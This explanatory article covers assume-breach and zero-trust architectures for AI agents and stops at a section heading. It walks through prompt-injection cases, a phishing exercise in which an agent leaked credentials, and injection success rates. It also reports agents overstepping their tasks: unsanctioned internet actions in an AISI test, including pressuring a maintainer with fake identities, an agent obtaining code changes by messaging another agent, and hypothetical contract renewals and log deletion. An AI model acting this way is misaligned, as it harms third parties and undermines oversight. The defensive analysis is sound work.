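# Assume-breach design for AI agents in production: reference architectures and their limits

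## From the network perimeter to assume breach

Assume-breach design means planning a computer system as if an attacker already controlled part of it, and limiting in advance what that part can do. The approach grew up around office networks, where that part was usually a laptop, a server or an employee's account. Organizations now apply it to AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools that let them read documents, query databases and send messages on live systems. Government bodies and companies have published reference architectures for this purpose. These are general designs that specify the components, controls and trust boundaries a system should have. They take most of their vocabulary from older work on networks, and many of their difficulties arise because agents differ from laptops.

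### The perimeter and its weakness

The perimeter model trusts whatever is inside a network boundary and uses firewalls to inspect what crosses it. Employees log in once and get access to a broad collection of files, applications and servers. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as SP 800-207, identifies the model's weakness. Once attackers are past the boundary, nothing hinders them from moving on to other machines, which security engineers call lateral movement. Someone who takes over a receptionist's computer through a malicious attachment can explore the internal network, collect more passwords and eventually reach the payroll server. The firewall doesn't inspect these steps because they all take place inside the boundary.

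Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers, crew and staff pass one checkpoint and are then trusted equally inside the terminal. The terminal is an "implicit trust zone", and the checkpoint cannot apply further rules to anyone already inside. They propose shrinking the zone by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

By 2020 the boundary had also become hard to locate, since a typical organization had remote staff, several cloud providers and contractors who brought their own devices. Efforts to rely less on it had begun years earlier. The US Department of Defense had worked on a strategy called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of the network's edge, and in 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicized the idea of "de-perimeterization". John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero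 trust", which caught on.

### Zero trust and the path of one request

Zero trust grants no trust by location. A request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café, and each decision depends on identity, context and policy. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request and with least privilege, on a network that its owner regards as compromised. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its work requires. They set out seven tenets:

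1. All data sources and computing services count as resources that need protection.
2. All communication gets the same protection, wherever on the network it starts.
3. Access lasts for one session, carries the least privilege the task needs, and opens no other resource.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using the requester's identity, the state of the device, past behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
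5. The organization monitors the condition of all its devices and applications and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (who is asking) and authorization (what they may do) come before access, and the organization re-evaluates both while the access lasts.
7. The organization collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

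The tenets describe an ideal, and Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences indefinitely. This seems to match current practice. In the newsletter Resilient Cyber, a practitioner who worked on zero trust in US federal agencies judges, without survey data, that most organizations are still between the first and second of the four stages in the US government's maturity model.

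Two components carry out the checks. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which executes it by opening or closing a connection. These components communicate over a separate channel, the control plane, which ordinary devices cannot reach directly.

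Rose and colleagues illustrate the process with an employee who wants to open the human resources database from a company laptop. A small client program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine combines five kinds of input: the request, including the laptop's operating system and patch level; the record of the employee and her privileges; the record of the laptop, compared with its present state; the database's minimum requirements, such as a second login factor; and current intelligence about attacks. Some organizations refuse any request that fails one of their criteria. Others compute a weighted score and compare it with a threshold, so a low score may let the employee read a file but not change it.

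If the request is approved, the administrator sends connection details (an address, a port, a session key) to the client program and to a gateway directly in front of the database. The client and gateway together form the enforcement point in this design. They connect and begin exchanging encrypted data. The administrator closes the connection when the work ends, or earlier if the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate.

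A policy engine can judge each request alone or compare it with the requester's recent history. In Rose and colleagues' example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. An engine that keeps a history may raise an alert when the count passes 100, whereas one that doesn't may treat the hundredth request like the first. History offers limited protection, since an attacker with an employee's valid credentials and laptop may still reach whatever that employee is allowed to reach.

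The design also concentrates risk in the engine and the administrator. Resources can communicate with each other only if both permit it, so an intruder who takes over the administrator can open connections that policy forbids. Rose and colleagues therefore want organizations to monitor both components and to log and audit every configuration change.

### What "assume breach" means

Assume breach is the rule of designing a system as if some component is already compromised, so that the effects are limited. The US National Security Agency (NSA) treats it as one of three principles of zero trust, beside "never trust, always verify" and "verify explicitly". NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) tells organizations to operate "under the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment", and its *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) stated the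 rule in nearly the same words. In practice, organizations refuse access unless a policy allows it, scrutinize every user, device and data flow, and continuously log configuration changes, accesses and traffic. The 2026 primer credits all three principles to SP 800-207. The seven tenets in SP 800-207 don't use the phrase "assume breach", but Rose and colleagues do write there that zero trust models assume an attacker is present.

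The phrase is older than any of these guides. In a post written years later, Microsoft dates its security strategy "called Assume Breach" to 2009. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper on how the company simulates breaches of its own cloud. News reports show that Debora Plunkett, who headed NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, expressed the idea, if not the exact phrase, on 16 December 2010, when she told a security forum, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in." Fox News presented the remark as a striking admission from a secretive agency, while eWeek called it "old advice".

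Assume breach is one principle of zero trust, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. NSA's 2021 guide uses both senses, describing the whole of zero trust as an "assumed breach" model one page before it lists assume breach as a single principle within it. Two scenarios from the guide show the difference. In one, an attacker steals an employee's password and tries it from an unknown machine. The machine fails its check, so verification alone keeps the attacker out. In the other, the attacker takes over the employee's own laptop, or is the employee. User and device both pass the check, and NSA accepts that "a level of compromise occurs". The damage stays limited only because the designers planned for attackers who pass the check by segmenting the network, giving the account few privileges and monitoring for odd behaviour.

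Another scenario, malicious code inside a trusted software product, most closely resembles a compromised AI agent, because the product is supposed to be on the network. In this scenario, NSA relies on tight privileges and on blocking every outbound connection that policy doesn't allow. All of these scenarios are hypothetical, and NSA gives no measurements of how much damage the controls prevent.

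Defence in depth means placing several layers of protection in front of something valuable, so that if one fails, others remain. *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* (Rash, 2010) conflates this with assume breach when it describes true security as multilayered and designed to expect breaches. The two are compatible, but a designer can add layers while assuming that none has been breached, and the layers may share a weakness. If a firewall, an application and a database all accept the same administrator's password, an attacker who steals it can get past all three. Under assume breach, the designer starts from a specific loss, such as an attacker controlling the administrator's account, and works out what that account could still do.

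Incident response begins when somebody discovers an intrusion. Microsoft lists the steps for its defenders: gather evidence, recognize it as a sign of compromise, alert the engineers, decide which alerts to investigate, establish how far the breach extends, plan how to contain or evict the intruder, carry out the plan, and recover. Microsoft includes rehearsing these steps in its assume-breach practice and employs a full-time "red team" to attack its live systems without warning the defenders. Incident response and assume breach therefore overlap in practice, but response depends on discovering the intruder, while a limit on what an account can reach applies even before discovery. This difference matters against the most sophisticated intruders, who Plunkett said "are going to go unnoticed on our networks".

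### An agent, its tools and a hostile email

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database query or an email sender. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of inputs. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. A tool call is only structured text. When the model produces one, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

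Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The harness connects to it, receives a list of tools with their descriptions, and sends calls in a standard format, so a company can add a calendar or a payments service without writing a custom connector. Each call names a tool and supplies its inputs but does not record which text led the model to make the call.

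Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails. The agent has one tool for looking up a customer's record and another for sending email, and the harness holds the credentials for both. When a customer writes about a late parcel, the harness passes the message to the model, runs the lookup the model requests, and returns the record. The model then writes a reply and calls the email tool. The next message contains hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up a different customer and send her address to the writer. The harness passes these to the model too. The model receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's as one stretch of text, with no reliable barrier between instructions to follow and text to process. It may make the two tool calls the stranger wanted, and the harness will run them with the shop's credentials.

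This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in content it reads. Resilient Cyber describes the same pairing of customer database and email, and points out that the access controls in such a case are "technically correct", since the agent had permission for every request it made. In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf, though they had in mind programs that manage network security.

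Zero trust for people and ordinary programs relies on regular behaviour. A program makes the calls in its code and an employee uses familiar applications, so a departure from routine is a useful warning sign. Resilient Cyber argues that agents break this expectation because even their developers cannot fully predict what they will do. The difference is one of degree, since employees also fall for fraudulent emails and some deliberately misuse valid access. But an agent can act across several systems at machine speed with nobody watching each step, so a single bad instruction can do more harm before anyone intervenes.

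One response is to build a new perimeter around the model, with filters that inspect its inputs and outputs. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that combine several language models and classes such filters as perimeter defences. Its objection is that an output filter acts only after the harmful content exists, and content that exists even briefly can leak information. The survey also describes a counterpart to lateral movement, in which the compromised output of one model becomes the malicious input of the next.

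Several guides published in 2026 start from assume breach for agents, which supposes that such filters will sometimes fail. The designer plans for an attacker who controls the agent's next tool call, and sets up the permissions, tools and execution environment so that the call can do little harm. Compared with the older models, this changes both what the system checks and how far the damage spreads when a check is wrong.

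| | Perimeter model | Zero trust for people and workloads | Assume breach for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has trust** | Everyone and everything inside the boundary | Nobody by location; a verified user and device, for one session | No agent's choice of action, even when its identity is genuine |
| **What the system checks** | Traffic that crosses the boundary, and the login | Identity, device condition, context and policy | Identity, plus the action, its inputs and its fit with the task |
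| **When it checks** | On entry | Before each session and again during it | Before each action takes effect |
| **If the check is wrong** | The intruder moves freely from machine to machine | The intruder reaches whatever that account may reach | The harmful action goes through, and only limits outside the model contain it |

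## When the authorized agent is the breach

In the shop example, a customer's address went to a stranger even though nobody stole a password or forged an identity. The central difficulty in applying assume breach to agents is that an authorized agent can cause a breach by using its valid credentials and permissions for something the organization that runs it never asked for.

### Access, permission and authority

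An authorized agent can cause a breach without an attacker. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders from OpenAI, which sells agents, describes a hypothetical agent that processes a company's invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices aren't delayed. The rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

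Access, permission and authority usually go together, but an agent can have the first two without the third. The agent has access if its credentials and connections let it reach the payment system. It has permission if the system's rules allow the payment, for instance because the amount is under a limit. It has authority only if the payment is part of the task the organization gave it. Software can check access and permission against predefined lists and limits. But the task often exists only as a sentence such as "process this month's invoices", and deciding whether that covers a renewal requires interpretation.

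OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and a conventional program doing the same job. The employee recognizes that a renewal is a new commitment and asks a manager. The program stops because none of its rules cover a renewal. The agent can work out that a renewal would help with the invoices, and it can pay for one, so it may go ahead. OpenAI recommends giving the agent task-scoped authority, which covers one assigned task and ends with it, and requiring approval from outside the agent for any new commitment.

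### The confused deputy

Programmers met a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own system directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were destroyed.

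Hardy called the compiler a deputy because it acted for the customer while holding permissions from Tymshare. It could not record which of the two justified a particular write. His remedy was a capability, a token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A customer would have to hand the compiler a token for the output file, and no customer would have one for the billing records.

The shop's agent is a deputy in the same sense, since the stranger couldn't query the customer database and the agent could. Hardy's remedy applies in part. The shop could run each task with only the rights of the customer whose message started it, so looking up another customer would fail. This doesn't help with the invoice agent, which acts for its employer and properly holds its employer's rights. An agent's input also lacks the fixed place where a compiler receives a file name and the operating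 system can require a token, so the harness can't reliably tell whose instruction a tool call follows.

### Four causes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. External attackers may enter through the content an agent reads or through the software around it. These two routes call for different defences, so it is useful to count them separately, which makes four causes.

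To inject instructions, an attacker only has to write something the agent will read. Anthropic notes that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a hostile project description into the model's input, because only the text is malicious. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic adds that one such text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a target. The log then records a successful, authorized call. Anthropic concludes that the attack leaves no signal to detect afterwards. That seems slightly too strong. Nothing in the call itself marks it as wrong, but an investigator who knows the task might notice an odd recipient.

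A stolen credential is easier to deal with than a hijacked agent. The thief often connects from an unfamiliar machine, and replacing the credential shuts the thief out. A hijacked agent works from its usual machine and will receive the replacement credential. If the text that hijacked it is still in a mailbox or in the agent's stored memory, that text can hijack the agent again.

Sometimes the harmful instruction comes from the agent's own user. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. Anthropic says its model-level defences take the user's intent as their reference point,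 so they had nothing anomalous to detect in an instruction from the user. The company thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, and that only limits on outbound traffic and on which files the agent could read would have prevented the theft. The exercise tested one prompt and doesn't show how many employees would fall for such an email.

A malicious user can ask an agent to do harm without deceiving it, so the model's main defence is to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) shows that refusing such requests is a separate skill from resisting injection. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported, but in agent tests without production safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

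Agents can also exceed their task without any hostile instruction. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that helps the company respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report. In November 2025 the company replaced the underlying model, Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent found the cause, observed that no human had arrived, and used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic later made the practice routine. The agent had broken no rule, but by messaging another agent it had gained access to an ability its designers had left out.

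The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a far more serious case. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July.

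Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These shares are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left online. AISI had also deliberately opened internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within its scope, although agents also went outside the scope when it was solvable. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary company.

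*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls the AISI case an authority failure, in which an agent uses capabilities it already has to go beyond its task. The paper contrasts this with containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during tests. The distinction is useful, but the AISI case doesn't fit it perfectly. AISI's sandbox held and its settings allowed the traffic, but the agent also got around some of GitHub's network restrictions and broke GitHub's terms of service. This shows that an agent's operator may permit a request that the service receiving it forbids.

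Clinton writes that an agent that drifts from its owner's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". The two may look the same in an access log, but an insider has motives, may fear punishment and works at human speed. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report that found organizations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, which would be far too slow for an agent. One advantage with agents is that organizations can run them through thousands of trials before trusting them.

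A compromised tool or harness can cause harm even if the model behaves perfectly. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the developer had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, the harness read the project's settings at start-up and executed a command an attacker had put there, without any decision by the model. Tools can also change after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data.

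| Case | Who chooses the harmful action | What the access check finds | What makes it different |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen credential** | An outsider | A valid credential, often on an unfamiliar machine | A new credential ends the intrusion |
| **Human insider** | The employee | A valid person and device | Motive, fear of sanctions, human speed |
| **Injected instructions** | Whoever wrote the content | The genuine agent and a permitted request | The same text can work on many agents, and a new credential doesn't help |
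| **Deceived or malicious user** | The user, or whoever deceived the user | A genuine user and agent | The instruction arrives through the proper channel |
| **Agent's own error or misaligned pursuit of a goal** | No person | The genuine agent and a permitted request | There is no attacker to block, and a model upgrade can bring it on |
| **Compromised tool or harness** | Whoever altered or exploited the software | Approved software | The model may have done nothing wrong |

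### The argument for limiting effects

The case for assume breach with agents rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. An access check tests identity and policy, meaning who is making a request and whether the rules allow it.
2. A hijacked or mistaken agent can pass both tests, because it is the genuine agent and can do harm with actions the rules allow.
3. Nobody can yet make such failures rare enough to ignore.
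4. A design that controls only entry will therefore let some harmful actions through, so it must also limit their effects.

The second premise is only that an agent *can* pass ordinary controls. If injected text contains an instruction to use a tool the agent lacks, those controls work and nothing happens. The conclusion is also modest, since it leaves open which limits to choose and how much remaining harm, or blast radius, is acceptable. The third premise is a claim about frequency, which can be tested for prompt injection using existing measurements.

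### How often injection succeeds

Most of the published figures come from the companies that make the models, often using tests built by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% success rate with one attempt and 63% with 100. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1% with one attempt and 5–6% with 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure.

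Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models scored too close to perfect. The replacement uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. On it, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. In late 2026 Gray Swan began publishing results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

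| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

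The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also involves a competitor's model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests produced an average of 3.77% for attacks hidden in content and about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

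A low success rate per attack can still add up over many attempts. If each hostile input succeeds with probability *p*, and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 1,000, that chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attack attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate per attempt would rise to 99% after 100 attempts, but the rate in the test was 63%. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in computer use, where the model operates a screen and keyboard, by letting an automated attacker try 200 times in each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, at least one would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

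This happens because some combinations of text, task and model are much weaker than others. Suppose that one hostile text in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen text 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of any success, whereas one who sends 1,000 independently chosen texts has a 63% chance. Repeating the same text therefore adds less to the attacker's chances than the formula implies. Adaptation increases those chances, because an attacker who finds a text that works can send it to every organization using the same model. The phishing prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs, which suggests how often such a text might keep working. Repeated attempts also make a defender more likely to notice. The 63% in the worked example illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

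Additional safeguards reduce the rates further. In browser tests with Anthropic's strongest set, which screens incoming content and outgoing tool calls, none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Without those safeguards, between 3.7% and 4.3% of attempts succeeded. The result with safeguards is the best evidence against the third premise, though it comes from the vendor. Even if the attempts were independent, 1,290 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%. The premise also covers failures unrelated to injected content, such as an overreaching agent or a deceived employee.

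### Would stricter permissions be enough?

One objection is that an agent that can do harm within its permissions has too many of them, and that correct least privilege would remove the problem without any new theory. Tightening permissions is often good advice. The shop's agent didn't need to look up every customer, and Claude Code didn't need to read cloud credentials for routine setup. Clinton tells companies that fear losing a database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools so that the agent can't call it.

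The same permission often allows both the right action and the wrong one. An agent that pays invoices uses the same permission to pay a well-forged invoice as to pay a genuine one. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that may read sensitive data and send messages outside the company, a combination that creates a path for a leak. Anthropic's incident-response agent had narrow, carefully reviewed permissions, but it still obtained a code change by asking another agent.

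A defender of the objection could reply that *correct* least privilege would allow only the particular actions the organization wants. That makes the objection true by definition, but someone, or some program, would then have to decide before each action whether it belongs to the task. Permissions were supposed to settle that question of authority. Clinton's "least agency", the narrowest capability that still completes the task, is a sensible target for those decisions, but it still leaves the agent with the capability the task needs.

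### Does zero trust already cover this?

A second objection is that all of this is correct but not new. Zero trust already assumes an intruder and checks every request, and NSA's scenarios include a malicious employee. The objection is right about the principles, and OpenAI presents its advice as an extension of zero trust and other established practice.

In Rose and colleagues' human resources example, none of the policy engine's inputs describes why the employee wants the records. This gap is tolerable for an employee, because she usually knows what her job is and asks when unsure. When an agent makes the request, its reason is the part most likely to be wrong, and checking more often doesn't help if every check leaves that reason out. A history of past behaviour would also be unlikely to expose an agent that sent a single email to the wrong address.

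Bhushan, who designs authorization systems for companies, wants policy engines to evaluate each action together with the task and the chain of delegation behind it. He argues that this context can disappear as a request passes from a person to an application, an agent, a tool and a database, because an access token proves only that someone granted a certain scope. A record of the whole chain would let the engine detect a tool call unrelated to any assigned task. It would help less with the invoice agent, because its genuine instruction to process invoices doesn't specify whether that includes renewals. In the phishing exercise, the chain would have led back to a real employee who had asked Claude to run the prompt.

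## What the published architectures require

By the summer of 2026, organizations could draw on several published designs for limiting what a hijacked or mistaken agent can do. Three of them cover an agent's whole working life. The first is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) did so on 1 May. Anthropic published *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) later in May, and OpenAI published the guide that contains the invoice example in August.

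Other bodies have done related work. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, issued the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks. Microsoft released a framework called Zero Trust for AI in March 2026. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative and has published an analysis of responses to its request for information on agent security. In May 2026 the six agencies still considered the relevant standards immature. All three guides are voluntary.

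### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, which delays detection. The agencies call this a confused deputy, the problem Hardy described at Tymshare.

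Design and configuration risks come from how developers assemble the system. For example, a customer support agent might check its authorization only at start-up and reuse the result. An attacker who later takes over the agent's scheduling component could then use the old "allow" decision to reach account management functions. If the agents are weakly separated, the attacker could also move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

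Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways and agents that someone manipulates. For example, an agent told to maximize uptime might turn off security updates because they cause reboots. In the agencies' manipulation scenario, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent has write access to the logs and deletes them.

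Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. For example, a small coordination fault can make a group of agents plan the same work repeatedly until they run short of computing resources. Some agents then begin to produce false results, which others accept. One agent then selects a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread through the group.

Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents contributed to a wrong payment, investigators may be unable to work out which one caused it.

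The categories overlap, since the patching agent needed excessive privileges to delete the logs. But the cases fit assume breach well, because in four of the five the harm involves a component or person already inside the system.

Unlike the two companies, the agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether a simpler solution would do or whether they could drop the process altogether. Anthropic's strictest tier is meant for regulated industries and national-security uses, and OpenAI expects well-governed agents to take on increasingly ambitious work. The companies accept higher stakes in exchange for stronger controls, while the agencies want both strong controls and low stakes. The agencies' guide isn't entirely consistent, because it also recommends approval by several agents and a human for "high stakes actions", which an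 agent confined to low-risk tasks should never reach. The most sensible reading is that this approval is a backstop for tasks that turn out to be riskier than expected.

### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic sorts its controls into three tiers, but its announcement and its guide appear to name them differently. The announcement lists Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, and Varonis' *Zero Trust for AI Agents* repeats those names. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and Sprinto list Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium quotes Anthropic's prediction that Advanced controls will become the Enterprise standard and Enterprise controls will become Foundation, so the second set is almost certainly the guide's. The difference matters to buyers because "Advanced" is the middle tier in one list and the top tier in the other.

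The confusion is hard to clear up from the guide itself. jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, an unofficial set of notes, reports that the free download contains only eight of the guide's 34 pages. Many readers will therefore learn about the tiers from companies that sell products to implement them.

According to Pomerium, the Foundation level is the minimum and is enough on its own only for small teams. Most organizations should aim for Enterprise, and Advanced is for places where a breach would have severe consequences. At Foundation, an agent needs an identity it can prove cryptographically, because anyone can copy a plain label. It also needs short-lived tokens, because Anthropic no longer accepts permanent API keys (passwords that programs use) even at this level. Enterprise adds managed certificates and mutual authentication, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are.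 Advanced keeps the agent's keys in dedicated hardware and requires attestation, proof that the agent is running the expected code.

Permissions follow the same pattern. Foundation assigns them by role and denies everything else. Enterprise also bases them on circumstances such as the time and the sensitivity of the data. Only Advanced re-evaluates authorization at every action. The agencies recommend a fresh check for each request, and not only at high-risk organizations, while OpenAI wants one for each consequential action. Under Anthropic's ordering, a company that stops at Foundation will know exactly which agent made a harmful request but will have little beyond role-based permissions to stop it.

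### Impossible or merely tedious

Anthropic proposes choosing controls by whether they make an attack impossible or just tedious. According to jc-aiwiki, controls that fail this test include rate limits, unusual network ports, login codes sent by text message, and extra machines an intruder has to pass through. They once worked because human attackers get tired or run out of time, but Anthropic expects them to weaken against automated attackers with "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost". It prefers credentials bound to hardware, tokens that expire, cryptographic identity, and networks that lack the path an attacker would need.

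Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls the test the most useful idea in the guide but doubts the premise about cost, because attackers who use AI agents also pay for the text their models process and so have limited budgets.

If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker can expect to spend *c*/*p* for one success. At 10 cents per attempt and a 1% success rate, a success costs $10 on average. A control that cuts the rate to 0.01% raises that to $1,000, which might deter someone who wants one customer's address, but not someone who wants access to a payment system.

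Controls that make an attack tedious also delay it. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average, and a limit of ten attempts an hour would spread these over about 42 days. The delay helps if somebody investigates the alerts in the meantime.

Some of Anthropic's recommendations would fail a strict version of the test. Its Advanced tier includes classifiers that screen incoming text, which make injection less likely but not impossible. Expiring tokens hinder someone who steals them, but not an agent that has been hijacked. The test also has to be applied to a specific attack. Removing a "delete" tool makes deletion through that tool impossible, but an agent that can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) may still be able to delete the same files.

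The test is easy to confuse with the distinction between hard and soft boundaries, which Resilient Cyber also finds in Anthropic's guide. Software outside the model enforces a hard boundary, whereas a soft one depends on the model following an instruction, such as "ask before deleting files". A rate limit is a hard boundary because the agent can't override it, but it only slows an attack. Anthropic wants developers to set hard boundaries first and never rely on a soft boundary alone to prevent a catastrophic action. OpenAI says that advisory checks, such as a second model's opinion, must not be the only protection against effects that should never happen automatically.

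Resilient Cyber classes human approval as soft, which is true only if the agent decides when to ask for it. If the harness holds every payment until a person approves it, the agent does not make that decision. The agencies therefore want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval.

### Least agency

Least privilege limits what an agent can access. Least agency, which OWASP promotes and Anthropic adopts, also limits what the agent can do with that access. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to OWASP's agentic security initiative, describes an agent that needs information from a database. Its developers could give it a tool that runs any query or a narrower one that takes a fixed set of inputs.

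Suppose the narrow tool takes an order number and returns that order. A hijacked agent could copy every customer's record in a single call with the general tool, but would have to go through the order numbers one at a time with the narrow one. If the narrow tool also allows only 50 lookups a day, copying 10,000 orders would take 200 days.

"Least agency" doesn't yet have a settled meaning. In jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's guide, it restricts what each tool can do, how often and where. Resilient Cyber defines it as the minimum autonomy a task needs, and Diffuser's definition includes how closely a human watches. Pomerium describes it as granting minimum permissions when they are needed, which is hardly more than least privilege. A product could meet Pomerium's definition with short-lived permissions and still let an agent take a hundred steps unsupervised.

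Diffuser considers least agency an extension of least privilege. This is fair for tools, because a narrower tool is a finer permission. Autonomy is harder to fit, because the number of steps an agent may take before a person checks its work isn't a right to access anything. The agencies address it through "graduated autonomy", in which an organization starts an agent with little independence and adds more as evaluations support it.

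### Where OpenAI places controls

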